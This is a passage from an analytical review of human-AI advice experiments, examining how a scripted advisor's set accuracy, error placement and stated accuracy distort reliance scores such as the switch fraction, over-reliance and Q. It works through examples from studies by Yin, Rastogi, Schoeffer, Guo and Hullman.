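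The AI named the best machine in only five of the eight trials, or 62.5%. When the researchers measured reliance, they used the stricter standard and counted anyone who accepted a middling recommendation as over-relying. The same advisor was therefore 75% accurate for one of their measures and 62.5% accurate for another.

Half points also raise the score people can get by guessing. Someone who picks a machine at random averages 0.5 on this scale, so an advisor at 0.75 is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The advisor in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues was also 75% accurate, but guessing there worked only about one time in ten, so that advisor was a much larger improvement over guessing.

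In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with an automated aid that was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others. The aid displayed its calculations along with its recommendation, and the researchers counted a mission as reliable only if both were correct. Sometimes the aid miscalculated but still recommended the right vehicle, so its recommendations were right more often than the 65% and 90% suggest. Comparing these figures with those from an ordinary advice experiment would therefore underrate the aid.

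### What participants can notice

Gegoff and colleagues described the aid to one group as "only reasonably reliable automation" and to the other as highly reliable but not perfect, without telling either group its exact reliability. After each mission, they told all participants whether the recommendation and the calculations had been right. Participants with the more reliable aid trusted it more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and made correct decisions faster (14.3 seconds on average against 17.2).

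The effect on reliance was less uniform. When the recommendation was right, participants accepted it and correctly judged the calculations 93% of the time with the more reliable aid and 88% with the less reliable one. This difference came from people who saw a less detailed display; reliability made no detectable difference among those who could see how the aid had reached its scores. When the recommendation was wrong, people with the detailed display rejected it 76% of the time with the less reliable aid and 65% with the more reliable one, though those with the more reliable aid saw at most 12 such missions each.

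Ninety of the 120 missions were identical in both groups, including whether the aid was right, and the researchers found the same effects when they analyzed only those. This means participants were reacting to what they believed about the aid, not just to different cases. But the researchers changed the description of the aid and the feedback together, so their results can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

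An advisor's accuracy can have little effect on behavior when participants receive no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants without feedback did not adjust their reliance to the advisor's quality, although their ratings of the advisors still reflected it to some degree. In one of the experiments, participants' estimates of how often human advisors erred tracked the advisors' actual records, but their reliance did not.

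Researchers sometimes withhold feedback on purpose. The augmented-reality researchers gave no feedback during the main trials and no information about the AI's accuracy, because they wanted differences in reliance to come from the display and not from changing trust. This is reasonable for comparing displays, but it limits what we can learn from their results about how people treat an AI they know to be 75% accurate.

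Participants also have to know which cases an accuracy level applies to. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes two experiments in which people sorted shapes with the help of automated cues. The first presented high and low reliability in separate blocks. The second mixed the levels at random, and reliability then affected performance less, while the correctness of the individual cue affected it more. One would expect this if people build up an impression of an advisor over a run of cases. But even a run may not be enough. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an aid became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for another, and the researchers detected no difference in trust between the groups or over time.

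It is hard to measure how accurate participants think an advisor is separately from how much they trust it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions and also estimated its accuracy. The two answers correlated at 0.87, so the accuracy question added little to the trust question. Asking participants to estimate the advisor's total errors over the session might separate the two better, since researchers can compare that estimate with a known count.

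### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the accuracy people were told a model had from the accuracy they observed. Nearly 3,800 crowd workers took part in their three experiments. For each of 40 speed-dating events, workers predicted whether one person would want to meet the other again, before and after seeing a model's prediction. They got no feedback on individual events, but after the first 20 they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's.

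The main measure was switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the worker moved to the model's answer. In the first experiment, the researchers told different groups that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and gave a fifth group no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, and 80% of the first 20 were correct. Before the feedback screen, workers switched more often if told 90% or 95% than if told 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching at this stage. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

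The second experiment used stated accuracies of 60% and 90% with a model that was right either 55% or 100% of the time. The stated figure continued to influence workers after they learned that the model had been right every time, but the researchers could no longer detect any influence after workers learned that it had been right 55% of the time.

In the third experiment, the researchers varied stated and observed accuracy independently. They told workers that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, and made it right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 events. All groups then saw the same predictions for the last 20 events, so any difference in switching there had to come from the stated accuracy or the earlier results. Observed accuracy had a clear effect at both stated levels. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even for the model that had been right only 55% of the time. Yin and colleagues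 suggest that this differs from the second experiment because the gap between the stated accuracies, 50% and 90%, was wider.

Much of this behavior is sensible, because 20 cases are weak evidence. A model that is truly 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, and one that is 70% accurate will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. Workers who had heard either figure could reasonably keep believing it after seeing 80% accuracy. But a 90% accurate model would get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so people who had heard 90% should have discarded the figure after seeing 11 out of 20. The second experiment is consistent with them doing so, but the third suggests that some did not.

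The feedback screen complicates the comparison because it presented the model's record as a percentage, so workers didn't have to notice any errors themselves. The study's "observed accuracy" was in practice a second stated figure, about cases the workers had just seen. People who have to keep count from trial to trial may respond less strongly.

The screen also showed workers their own accuracy. In the first experiment, all ten groups (five stated accuracies, each with and without a bonus) agreed with the model more after the screen than before it, including workers who had been told the model was 95% accurate and had just learned that its accuracy so far was 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had done at least as well as the model, and Yin and colleagues conclude from further analysis that people were mostly comparing the model with themselves. If the screen had shown only the model's accuracy,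 the workers who expected 95% might well have relied on the model less.

The stated figures were also true. The researchers trained four models, measured accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 cases held back from training, and picked events on which all four made the same predictions. They argue that their statement was therefore "not a deception". But they knew that the model with 95% accuracy on those 500 cases would be right on only 80% of the events that workers saw. This is a good way to vary stated accuracy without inventing figures, though it still leads participants to expect an accuracy they won't get.

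*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later extended the design by studying the model's confidence in each prediction alongside its stated and observed accuracy. Other experimenters have given everyone the same advice and changed only the wording of the accuracy figure.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictitious disease by which of two cell colors was more common. The students could do this well without help. A simulated AI labeled each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The real error rate was 16.7%, which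 the researchers rounded to make the instructions easier to understand.

Students who had read "20% wrong" followed the wrong advice 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read "80% correct" and 29% for those given no figure. This order fits the idea that mentioning errors makes people more careful, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The only reliable difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. According to the paper's abstract, emphasizing errors helped more than emphasizing accuracy, but this experiment doesn't provide enough evidence for that claim.

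At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had been told no accuracy figure guessed 22.3%, the closest to the true rate, but they had followed wrong advice most often. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27.3% and the "80% correct" group 35%. As in the experiments without feedback, people's impression of an advisor's accuracy poorly predicted how they had used it.

Earlier results are mixed on whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which describing a diagnostic aid as "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect" made a difference, and one by Kim and Song in which the wording made no difference. Kim and Song's participants accepted fewer recommendations after reading either version than after reading no figure. Any mention of accuracy may remind people that the AI can be wrong. In Vicente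 and Matute's second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias, with no percentage, also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

This seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiments, in which people given no accuracy figure relied on the model about as much as those told it was 60% or 70% accurate, and less than those told 90% or 95%. One possible explanation is that people start with their own assumption about how good an AI is, and a stated figure raises reliance if it is above that assumption and lowers it if it is below. If so, a group given no figure is not a neutral baseline, and its behavior may change as the public gets used to better AI. The experiments also measured different things. Vicente and Matute looked at wrong advice that participants could recognize, whereas Yin and colleagues looked at all advice on a task where most people did worse than the model.

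The effect of a stated accuracy rate can also depend on what the decision is for. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to estimate the value of a house, showed them an estimate from either an algorithm or a human real estate agent, and let them revise their own. Some participants also saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate for the advisor. They received only one piece of advice, so they could not check the rate against experience. The rate increased reliance on the human agent in all cases. It also increased reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell the house, but the effect was weaker when they were reporting its value on a loan application. The researchers attribute this difference to accountability. They argue that people who expect others to review their decision pay more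 attention to the chance that the algorithm is wrong.

### An advisor described as 85% accurate

The widest gap between these accuracies is in an experiment by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They studied anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value, with the AI's recommendation as the starting value. They hypothesized that people would move away from wrong recommendations more often if they had more time.

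Forty-seven crowd workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with help from an AI, which was a simple statistical model. They first practiced on 15 students, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice students for whom it was about that accurate (with 15 cases, the nearest possible figure is 13 right, or 86.7%). The workers then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

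| Cases | Share the AI got right |
|---|---|
| Practice students, according to the instructions | 85% |
| All students in the training data | 70.8% |
| All students in the test data | 66.5% |
| The 36 test students, before the reversals | 80.6% |
| The 36 test students, as the workers saw them | 58.3% |

The fourth figure follows from the fifth: 58.3% of 36 is 21 correct predictions, and undoing the eight reversals makes 29.

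The workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The trend was barely statistically significant. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, even though a quarter of those predictions were wrong. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, suspects an error in the chart because the 10% figure is so low.

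Rastogi and colleagues explain that they stated a high accuracy because they had little time to induce anchoring. They defend the gap between 85% and 70.8% as realistic "if there is a distribution shift between the training and the test set", that is, if the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. People's trust in the AI would then be misplaced.

Such shifts do happen, and they were the starting point for Yin and colleagues. For example, a hospital may buy a system with a published accuracy of 85% and find that it does much worse on local patients. But the figures in this experiment differ for other reasons. Both 85% and 70.8% describe students from the training data, and they differ because the researchers chose favorable practice cases. Accuracy fell by only 4.3 points between the training and test data. Most of the remaining gap comes from the eight reversals. Without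 them, the workers would have seen 80.6% accuracy, close to the figure they had been given.

The experiment therefore imitates a shift imperfectly. A real shift produces errors on cases unfamiliar to the model, whereas Rastogi and colleagues reversed correct predictions on medium-difficulty student cases so that the workers would know enough to catch the errors. A real shift also gives people a chance to adapt. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), a controlled drop in the AI's quality caused a sharp loss at first, followed by a partial recovery. Rastogi and colleagues report averages over the test phase, which mix reasonable early trust with any later failure to adjust.

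Collins mainly objects to the word "bias". The workers had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice had confirmed it. Collins argues that this gave them a reasonable prior belief, and that using it was not a bias even if it led to worse decisions. In a later essay, Collins adds that researchers can't study anchoring bias after deliberately giving participants good reason to trust the AI.

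The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues provides numbers to test this argument. They again told people that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right only about 60% of the time in the test phase. Unaided participants were right 61.9% of the time. Suppose such a person disagrees with the AI on a pass-or-fail question, so that exactly one of them is right, and suppose their errors are independent. If the AI is 85% accurate, the probability that it is the one who is right is

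(0.85 × 0.381) / (0.85 × 0.381 + 0.15 × 0.619) ≈ 0.78.

If the AI is 60% accurate, the probability that it is right when it and a participant disagree is 0.48. Participants who believed the higher accuracy stated in the instructions were right to give way in most disagreements, while those who knew the true figure could have settled disagreements about as well by tossing a coin. The calculation assumes that participants and the AI make errors independently, which is probably false because some students are hard for everyone to assess, but it still supports Collins. A perfectly rational participant would have shown much of the behavior that the researchers call anchoring.

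The results also fit this reading. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, unaided participants were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% to 37.5% in three of the four groups that saw its predictions. The fourth group was right 43.8% of the time. It was the only one that learned whether the AI's confidence in each case was high or low, which partly corrected the claim of 85%. Over all cases, the four groups were right 61.0% to 61.9% of the time, about the same as unaided participants, because their gains from correct advice offset their losses from wrong advice.

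The objection doesn't affect the comparison between time limits in the first experiment. All the workers had heard the same claim, and the researchers varied the time at random, so the extra disagreement at 25 seconds is evidence about the effect of time, whatever the behavior is called. The design can't show how much people would have followed the reversed predictions if they had known how accurate the advice really was. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a second group that hears 58% and sees the same 36 students. If that group followed the wrong advice nearly as often, anchoring would be a fair description. The speed-dating experiments suggest that it would follow the advice less, because changing the stated accuracy in those experiments was enough to change how often people switched to identical predictions.

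## How the share of wrong advice changes the reliance scores

Many reliance scores average over correct and wrong advice, and researchers set the weights when they choose how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose two laboratories test the same person on the same kind of case, one with an advisor that is right half the time and the other with an advisor that is right 95% of the time. Even if she treats advice the same way in both, the laboratories will report different levels of reliance and different accuracy, and they may disagree about what she does wrong.

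### The formulas and a worked example

Raees and Papangelis counted the scores used in the 22 studies they reviewed. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for most of these, including:

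- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers
- Switch fraction = changes to the advisor's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the advice

The two relative scores cover only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their correct first answer when the advice is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) leaves out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether those people relied on the AI or on themselves.

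Now take a task with two options and a participant who accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, whatever the set accuracy. If the set accuracy is a:

agreement rate = 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a)

final accuracy = 0.9a + 0.6(1 − a)

The 0.6 is the share of wrong advice she rejects. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer.

The other scores depend on her first answers. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own, her errors are uncorrelated with the advisor's, and she never abandons an answer that the advisor confirms. In 100 cases with correct advice, she agrees from the start on 70 and switches to the advisor's answer on 20 of the other 30. In 100 cases with wrong advice, she makes the same mistake as the advisor on 30 and gives up a right answer on 10 of the other 70.

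| Score | Set accuracy 50% | Set accuracy 75% | Set accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 65% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Switch fraction | 30% | 43.8% | 60.9% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Final accuracy where she first disagreed | 80% | 75% | 68.8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Relative self-reliance | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Her switch fraction doubles from left to right, which a researcher could easily mistake for growing trust. Her accuracy after a disagreement falls, even though she handles each kind of disagreement the same way throughout. When the advisor is more accurate, she is wrong in more of the disagreements, and she less often ends up with the right answer in those cases. The relative scores stay the same because each covers only correct advice or only wrong advice.

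The set accuracy also changes the source of her mistakes. At 50%, four in five of her wrong final answers come from following wrong advice. At 95%, only about one in six do, and the rest come from rejecting correct advice. Researchers would therefore want to make her more skeptical if they used the 50% script, but less skeptical if they used the 95% script.

She also outperforms the advisor by 25 percentage points when its accuracy is set to 50% and by 7.5 points at 75%, but does 6.5 points worse than it at 95%. The two perform equally well when the advisor's accuracy is set to about 86%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. By that definition, her reliance is appropriate at 75% and inappropriate at 95%, even though her relative scores are the same at both levels.

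Even a score that looks conditional can depend on the error share if its denominator is too broad. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with two AI advisors. The paper reports that the teams missed 3.9% of opportunities for help and that AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. Taken literally, the second denominator includes cases where the advice was also correct and could not have misled anyone. On such a measure, the participant in the example would score 7.1% with accuracy set to 50% and 0.7% with accuracy set to 95%. The paper recommends that designers concentrate on under-reliance, but comparing 3.9% with 1.7% only weakly supports this if the second denominator is broader in this way.

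*Adjust for Trust* avoids the problem by counting switches separately for right and wrong advice. This helps it compare two AIs on the same task, one 71% accurate and the other 64%. Researchers who didn't collect people's answers before showing them advice can still estimate these rates from a control group that worked without AI. For each case, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI as the potential for change, and measures how far the advised group's answers moved from the control group's. If the whole control group agreed with the AI, it sets the acceptance rate for that case at zero. This probably makes people look more resistant to correct advice than they are, because unanimous agreement is most likely on easy cases that the AI gets right.

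### One error trial or five

Scores that cover only wrong advice avoid the weighting problem, but an accurate advisor leaves few trials to measure them on. In a session of 20 cases, an advisor that is right 75% of the time makes five errors, and one that is right 95% of the time makes one.

With five error trials, the participant who follows 40% of wrong advice scores between 20% and 60% in about 84% of sessions. Her score is still an imprecise estimate. If she follows the wrong advice on two of the five trials, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 5% to 85%. If the session has only one error trial and she follows the wrong advice, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

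A single error trial is even less useful for comparing people. Suppose a careful participant follows 20% of wrong advice and a careless one follows 60%. With one error trial each, the careful participant gets the better score only 48% of the time, and most of the other cases are ties. With five each, the careful participant gets the better score 86% of the time. Group averages are more dependable. For 100 people who all follow 40% of wrong advice, the average has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with one error trial each and about 4 with five.

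The experiment by He and colleagues shows how noisy these scores are in practice. They gave 249 people logic questions with four options, in two batches of six, and set the advice to be wrong on two questions in each batch. A person's relative self-reliance for a batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It was defined only if she had initially answered at least one of those two questions correctly. The standard deviations they report for this score in the first batch are between 0.43 and 0.47, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.

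Such noise can look like the effect of an intervention. Between the batches, some participants completed a tutorial that revealed their mistakes. Relative self-reliance then fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated their own score in the first batch, and rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among those who had overestimated it. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial harmed the first group and helped the second. But people who underestimate their score include many who did well by luck, and people who overestimate it include many who were unlucky, so both groups would have moved toward the average without a tutorial. Comparing them with similar participants who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was due to chance.

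### How much people follow and how well they choose

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how much advice people follow from how well they choose which advice to follow. Its framework covers two-option tasks where people see the advice together with the case and the AI does better than chance. In these tasks, final accuracy is the share of decisions where people follow correct advice plus the share where they override wrong advice.

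In one example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows seven of its recommendations. If she overrides exactly the three wrong ones, she gets everything right. Each time she overrides a correct recommendation instead, she makes two mistakes, because she rejects a right answer and accepts a wrong one. Her accuracy can therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, although she follows seven recommendations in every case.

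Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of advice than the AI gets right, and under-reliance as following a smaller share. The participant in the worked example follows 77.5% of the advice at 75% set accuracy, so she over-relies. With the same habits, she follows 87.5% at 95% set accuracy, so she under-relies.

They also show that to outperform an AI with accuracy a, a person must follow more than 2a − 1 of its advice. The threshold is 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 95% accuracy. She follows only 87.5% of the advice when the AI is 95% accurate, so she could not have outperformed it no matter which advice she rejected. Setting the accuracy that high makes it very hard for participants to improve on the AI.

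Schoeffer and colleagues measure how well people choose which advice to follow with a score, Q, which is 0 when accuracy is the lowest possible for the amount of advice followed and 1 when it is the highest. Q depends on the AI's accuracy, although in a 2024 version of the paper they describe it as independent of that accuracy and therefore suitable for comparing studies. For people who over-rely by their definition, Q simplifies to the share of overrides that were justified. For people who under-rely but still follow a good deal of advice, it simplifies to the share of wrong advice they overrode. The participant in the example scores 0.67 at 75% set accuracy and 0.60 at 95%.

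If someone over-relies and picks her overrides at random, her Q will on average equal the share of wrong advice, so chance performance also differs between studies. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated a Q of 0.29 for one condition of an experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the AI was right 67.4% of the time. For the baseline of their own experiment, where the AI was right 57.1% of the time, they calculated 0.53. Random overriding would have given a Q of about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. People in the second experiment chose their overrides better, but part of the gap in Q comes from the difference in AI accuracy.

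People are also more likely to outperform a weak advisor by chance. Someone who follows nine of ten recommendations and overrides one at random does better than the advisor whenever the overridden recommendation was wrong. This happens 40% of the time if the advisor is right on six of the ten and 10% of the time if it is right on nine. In short sessions with an inaccurate advisor, people who are guessing can therefore appear to improve on the AI.

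### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues begin with a contradiction in how researchers usually judge reliance. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

The framework resolves this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which corresponds to the switch fraction. They then calculate several levels of performance:

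1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
2. The benchmark is the performance of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between the answers.
3. The restricted benchmark is the best performance available to a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person does.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark, which is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted benchmark and the person's actual performance, which is the performance lost by following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which is the most that combining the two answers could add.

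The worked example shows how the advisor's preset accuracy affects this diagnosis. It assumes that an ideal decision-maker could tell from the case who is right in every disagreement. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy, without the final division.

| | Set accuracy 50% | Set accuracy 75% | Set accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's reliance level | 30% | 43.8% | 60.9% |
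| Ideal reliance level | 30% | 56.3% | 89.1% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Discrimination loss | 10 | 5 | 1 |

She falls 10 points short of the ideal at every advisor accuracy. At 50%, the whole loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. At 95%, nearly all of it comes from following the advisor too rarely. At 75%, she under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, which counts only disagreements with the advisor, but over-relies by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition. Scores in both frameworks still depend on the preset accuracy, but the decomposition shows what would help at a given accuracy.

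Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker gained little from the people's answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can complement each other.

Bansal and colleagues ran another experiment, using law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this caused little of the loss. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, and explanations that only make people more cautious would not have fixed that.

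The benchmark is hard to estimate because most cases in an experiment are unique, and researchers can't observe how often a rational person would be right on each. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the outcomes in the data as knowable in advance, which sets the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark, and report that the results confirmed their conclusions.

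### What a rational participant could have known

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, ask when researchers may describe participants' decisions as flawed at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. To call a decision flawed, researchers need a standard for a good one.
2. The right standard is the choice that would maximize the expected score of a rational person with the same information as the participant. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast said rain has not made a mistake if it stays dry.
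3. A rational person can identify that choice only if she knows the options, the scoring rule and enough about how the advice relates to the truth.
4. If the experiment leaves some of this out, participants have to guess it. Their decisions may then differ from the researchers' ideal because they guessed differently, not because they reasoned badly.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. The meal experiment did not use the same rule for both, since it paid a bonus only to the best performer in each batch but evaluated everyone by accuracy.

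*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment in which participants see facts about a defendant and a model's prediction, but never learn how likely the prediction is to be right or what the defendant did later. Many scripted experiments also withhold this kind of information, including the augmented-reality one with the coffee machines.

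When a participant who is right 70% of the time on her own disagrees with the advisor on a two-option question, the advisor is right 30% of the time if its accuracy is 50%, 56% if its accuracy is 75%, and 89% if its accuracy is 95%. She should keep her answer in the first case and switch in the other two, unless something about the question shows her who is right. If such participants aren't told the accuracy, one may reasonably assume 50% and never switch, while another assumes 95% and always switches. The researchers would record high under-reliance for the first and high over-reliance for the second, though neither has reasoned badly.

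The over-reliance score isn't a measure of error even when participants are told the AI's accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people do best by always following it when it is better than they are on average. If a simulated AI is 75% accurate and its errors are undetectable, a participant who is less accurate than that would do best by always following it, and her over-reliance score would be 100%.

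One possible reply is that participants can check the advice against the case. Hullman and colleagues answer that the experiment then also tests whether participants' background knowledge matches the researchers' assumptions. They suggest recording a first answer so that the analysis can account for that knowledge. Their answer is convincing for predictions about defendants or flight delays, but less so when the case itself settles the question. If a participant can count the colored cells in a tissue sample, accepting the wrong label is a mistake whatever the advisor's accuracy.

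Another reply is that withholding the figure is realistic, because people outside the laboratory seldom know how accurate their software is. Jessica Hullman disagrees in a blog post about the argument. She says that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work, and that leaving details out of the task description doesn't change this. A crowd worker who first saw an invented system five minutes ago has almost no idea of its accuracy, unlike a radiologist who has used a system for a year.

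Feedback could teach participants how accurate their advisor is, but only slowly. Over ten trials, an advisor that is 95% accurate has a 91% chance of making at most one error, and one that is 75% accurate has a 24% chance. A participant who has seen one error in ten trials therefore still can't be sure which of the two she has. Researchers who average reliance over the whole session also combine her early guesses about the advisor with what she learns later.

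The best reply is that many experiments don't need to judge participants' behavior. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that one display leads to more correct decisions than another, even if participants know nothing about the AI's accuracy. The objection applies when researchers call the behavior biased, because that claim requires that participants were given the information to do better.

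### Errors that are more frequent than in use

Scripted advisors are often wrong far more often than the systems they represent. He et al. set their advisor to be wrong a third of the time, while the real lung pathology model was wrong on 2.3% of observations. Reweighting the results by the real error rate can reverse a conclusion.

Suppose a warning makes a participant accept 20% of wrong advice instead of 40%, but also makes her accept 85% of correct advice instead of 90%. When the advisor's accuracy is set to 50%, the warning raises her final accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. At 75% it raises it by 1.25 points, and at 95% it lowers it by 3.75 points. The break-even point is 80%. Researchers who tested the warning only at 75% would recommend it, but it would do harm in a workplace where the system is right 95% of the time, unless following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting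 correct advice.

But people probably don't treat advice the same way when errors become rare. Dunning and colleagues, cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that people tend to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with the detailed display likewise rejected wrong recommendations less often when the aid was more reliable. Even the more reliable aid was wrong about one time in ten, so neither result shows how people behave when failures are very rare.

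If the trend continues, experiments with frequent advisor errors underestimate how often people will follow a given error in real use, and may also underestimate how well people do overall. Suppose that with a 95% accurate advisor, the participant accepts 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, instead of 90% and 40%. Her over-reliance is 50% higher, but her accuracy rises from 88.5% to 92.3%. Scrutinizing a reliable advisor less can therefore be sensible, though it leaves her less protected against its worst mistakes.

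At the other extreme, an advisor may err so often that nobody would keep using it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation can be worse than none when its reliability is below about 70%. Several simulated advisors in this field have a preset accuracy below that level.

The clearest evidence that people miss more of what is rare comes from research on medical screening, though it concerns rare diseases and not rare AI errors. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to ordinary screening work over several months, so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in this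 set, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

If five in a thousand screened women have breast cancer and an AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist working with it will encounter a missed cancer once in 2,000 mammograms. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Those errors were not all missed cancers, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a radiologist who encounters an error every few cases has far more reason to keep checking the AI. Radiologists' error rates in such an experiment therefore probably understate how often they would overlook a cancer the AI missed in routine screening.

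## On which cases the advisor is wrong

Researchers who want an advisor to be wrong on four of 20 cases can choose the four at random, choose cases that share some feature, or choose the ones people find hardest. The advisor's set accuracy is 80% whichever method they use, but participants notice errors far more readily on some cases than on others, and on hard cases many would have given the same wrong answer without advice.

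### Random, systematic and difficulty-linked errors

Errors are random if every case has the same chance of carrying wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues, for example, randomly chose which patients had false X-ray findings, separately for each student. Errors are systematic if the advisor is wrong whenever a case has a certain feature. For example, an advisor might call every hotel review under 50 words fake. Errors are difficulty-linked if they fall mainly on cases that unaided people get wrong, or mainly on cases they get right. Errors can be both systematic and difficulty-linked, for example if the advisor is wrong on short reviews and those are also the hardest to judge.

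If researchers randomly draw the cases that carry wrong advice only once and show the same set to everyone, the errors may fall mostly on hard cases or mostly on easy ones. With four errors in 20 cases, there is a 29% chance that at least three fall on the harder half of the cases, and the same chance that at least three fall on the easier half. Drawing a new set for each participant evens this out across the sample.

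### Error correlation in a two-option task

Error correlation is the degree to which the advisor is wrong on the same cases as an unaided person. With answers scored as right or wrong, researchers can use the ordinary correlation coefficient, r. It is 0 if the advisor errs no more often on the cases she gets wrong than on the others, and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases. If she is wrong with probability p and the advisor with probability q, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

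pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If a person and an advisor are each right 80% of the time on a two-option task, and their errors have correlation r, the share of cases where both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16r. That share and the two accuracies determine how often both are right and how often only one is.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
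| Only the person right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the advisor right | 16 | 8 |
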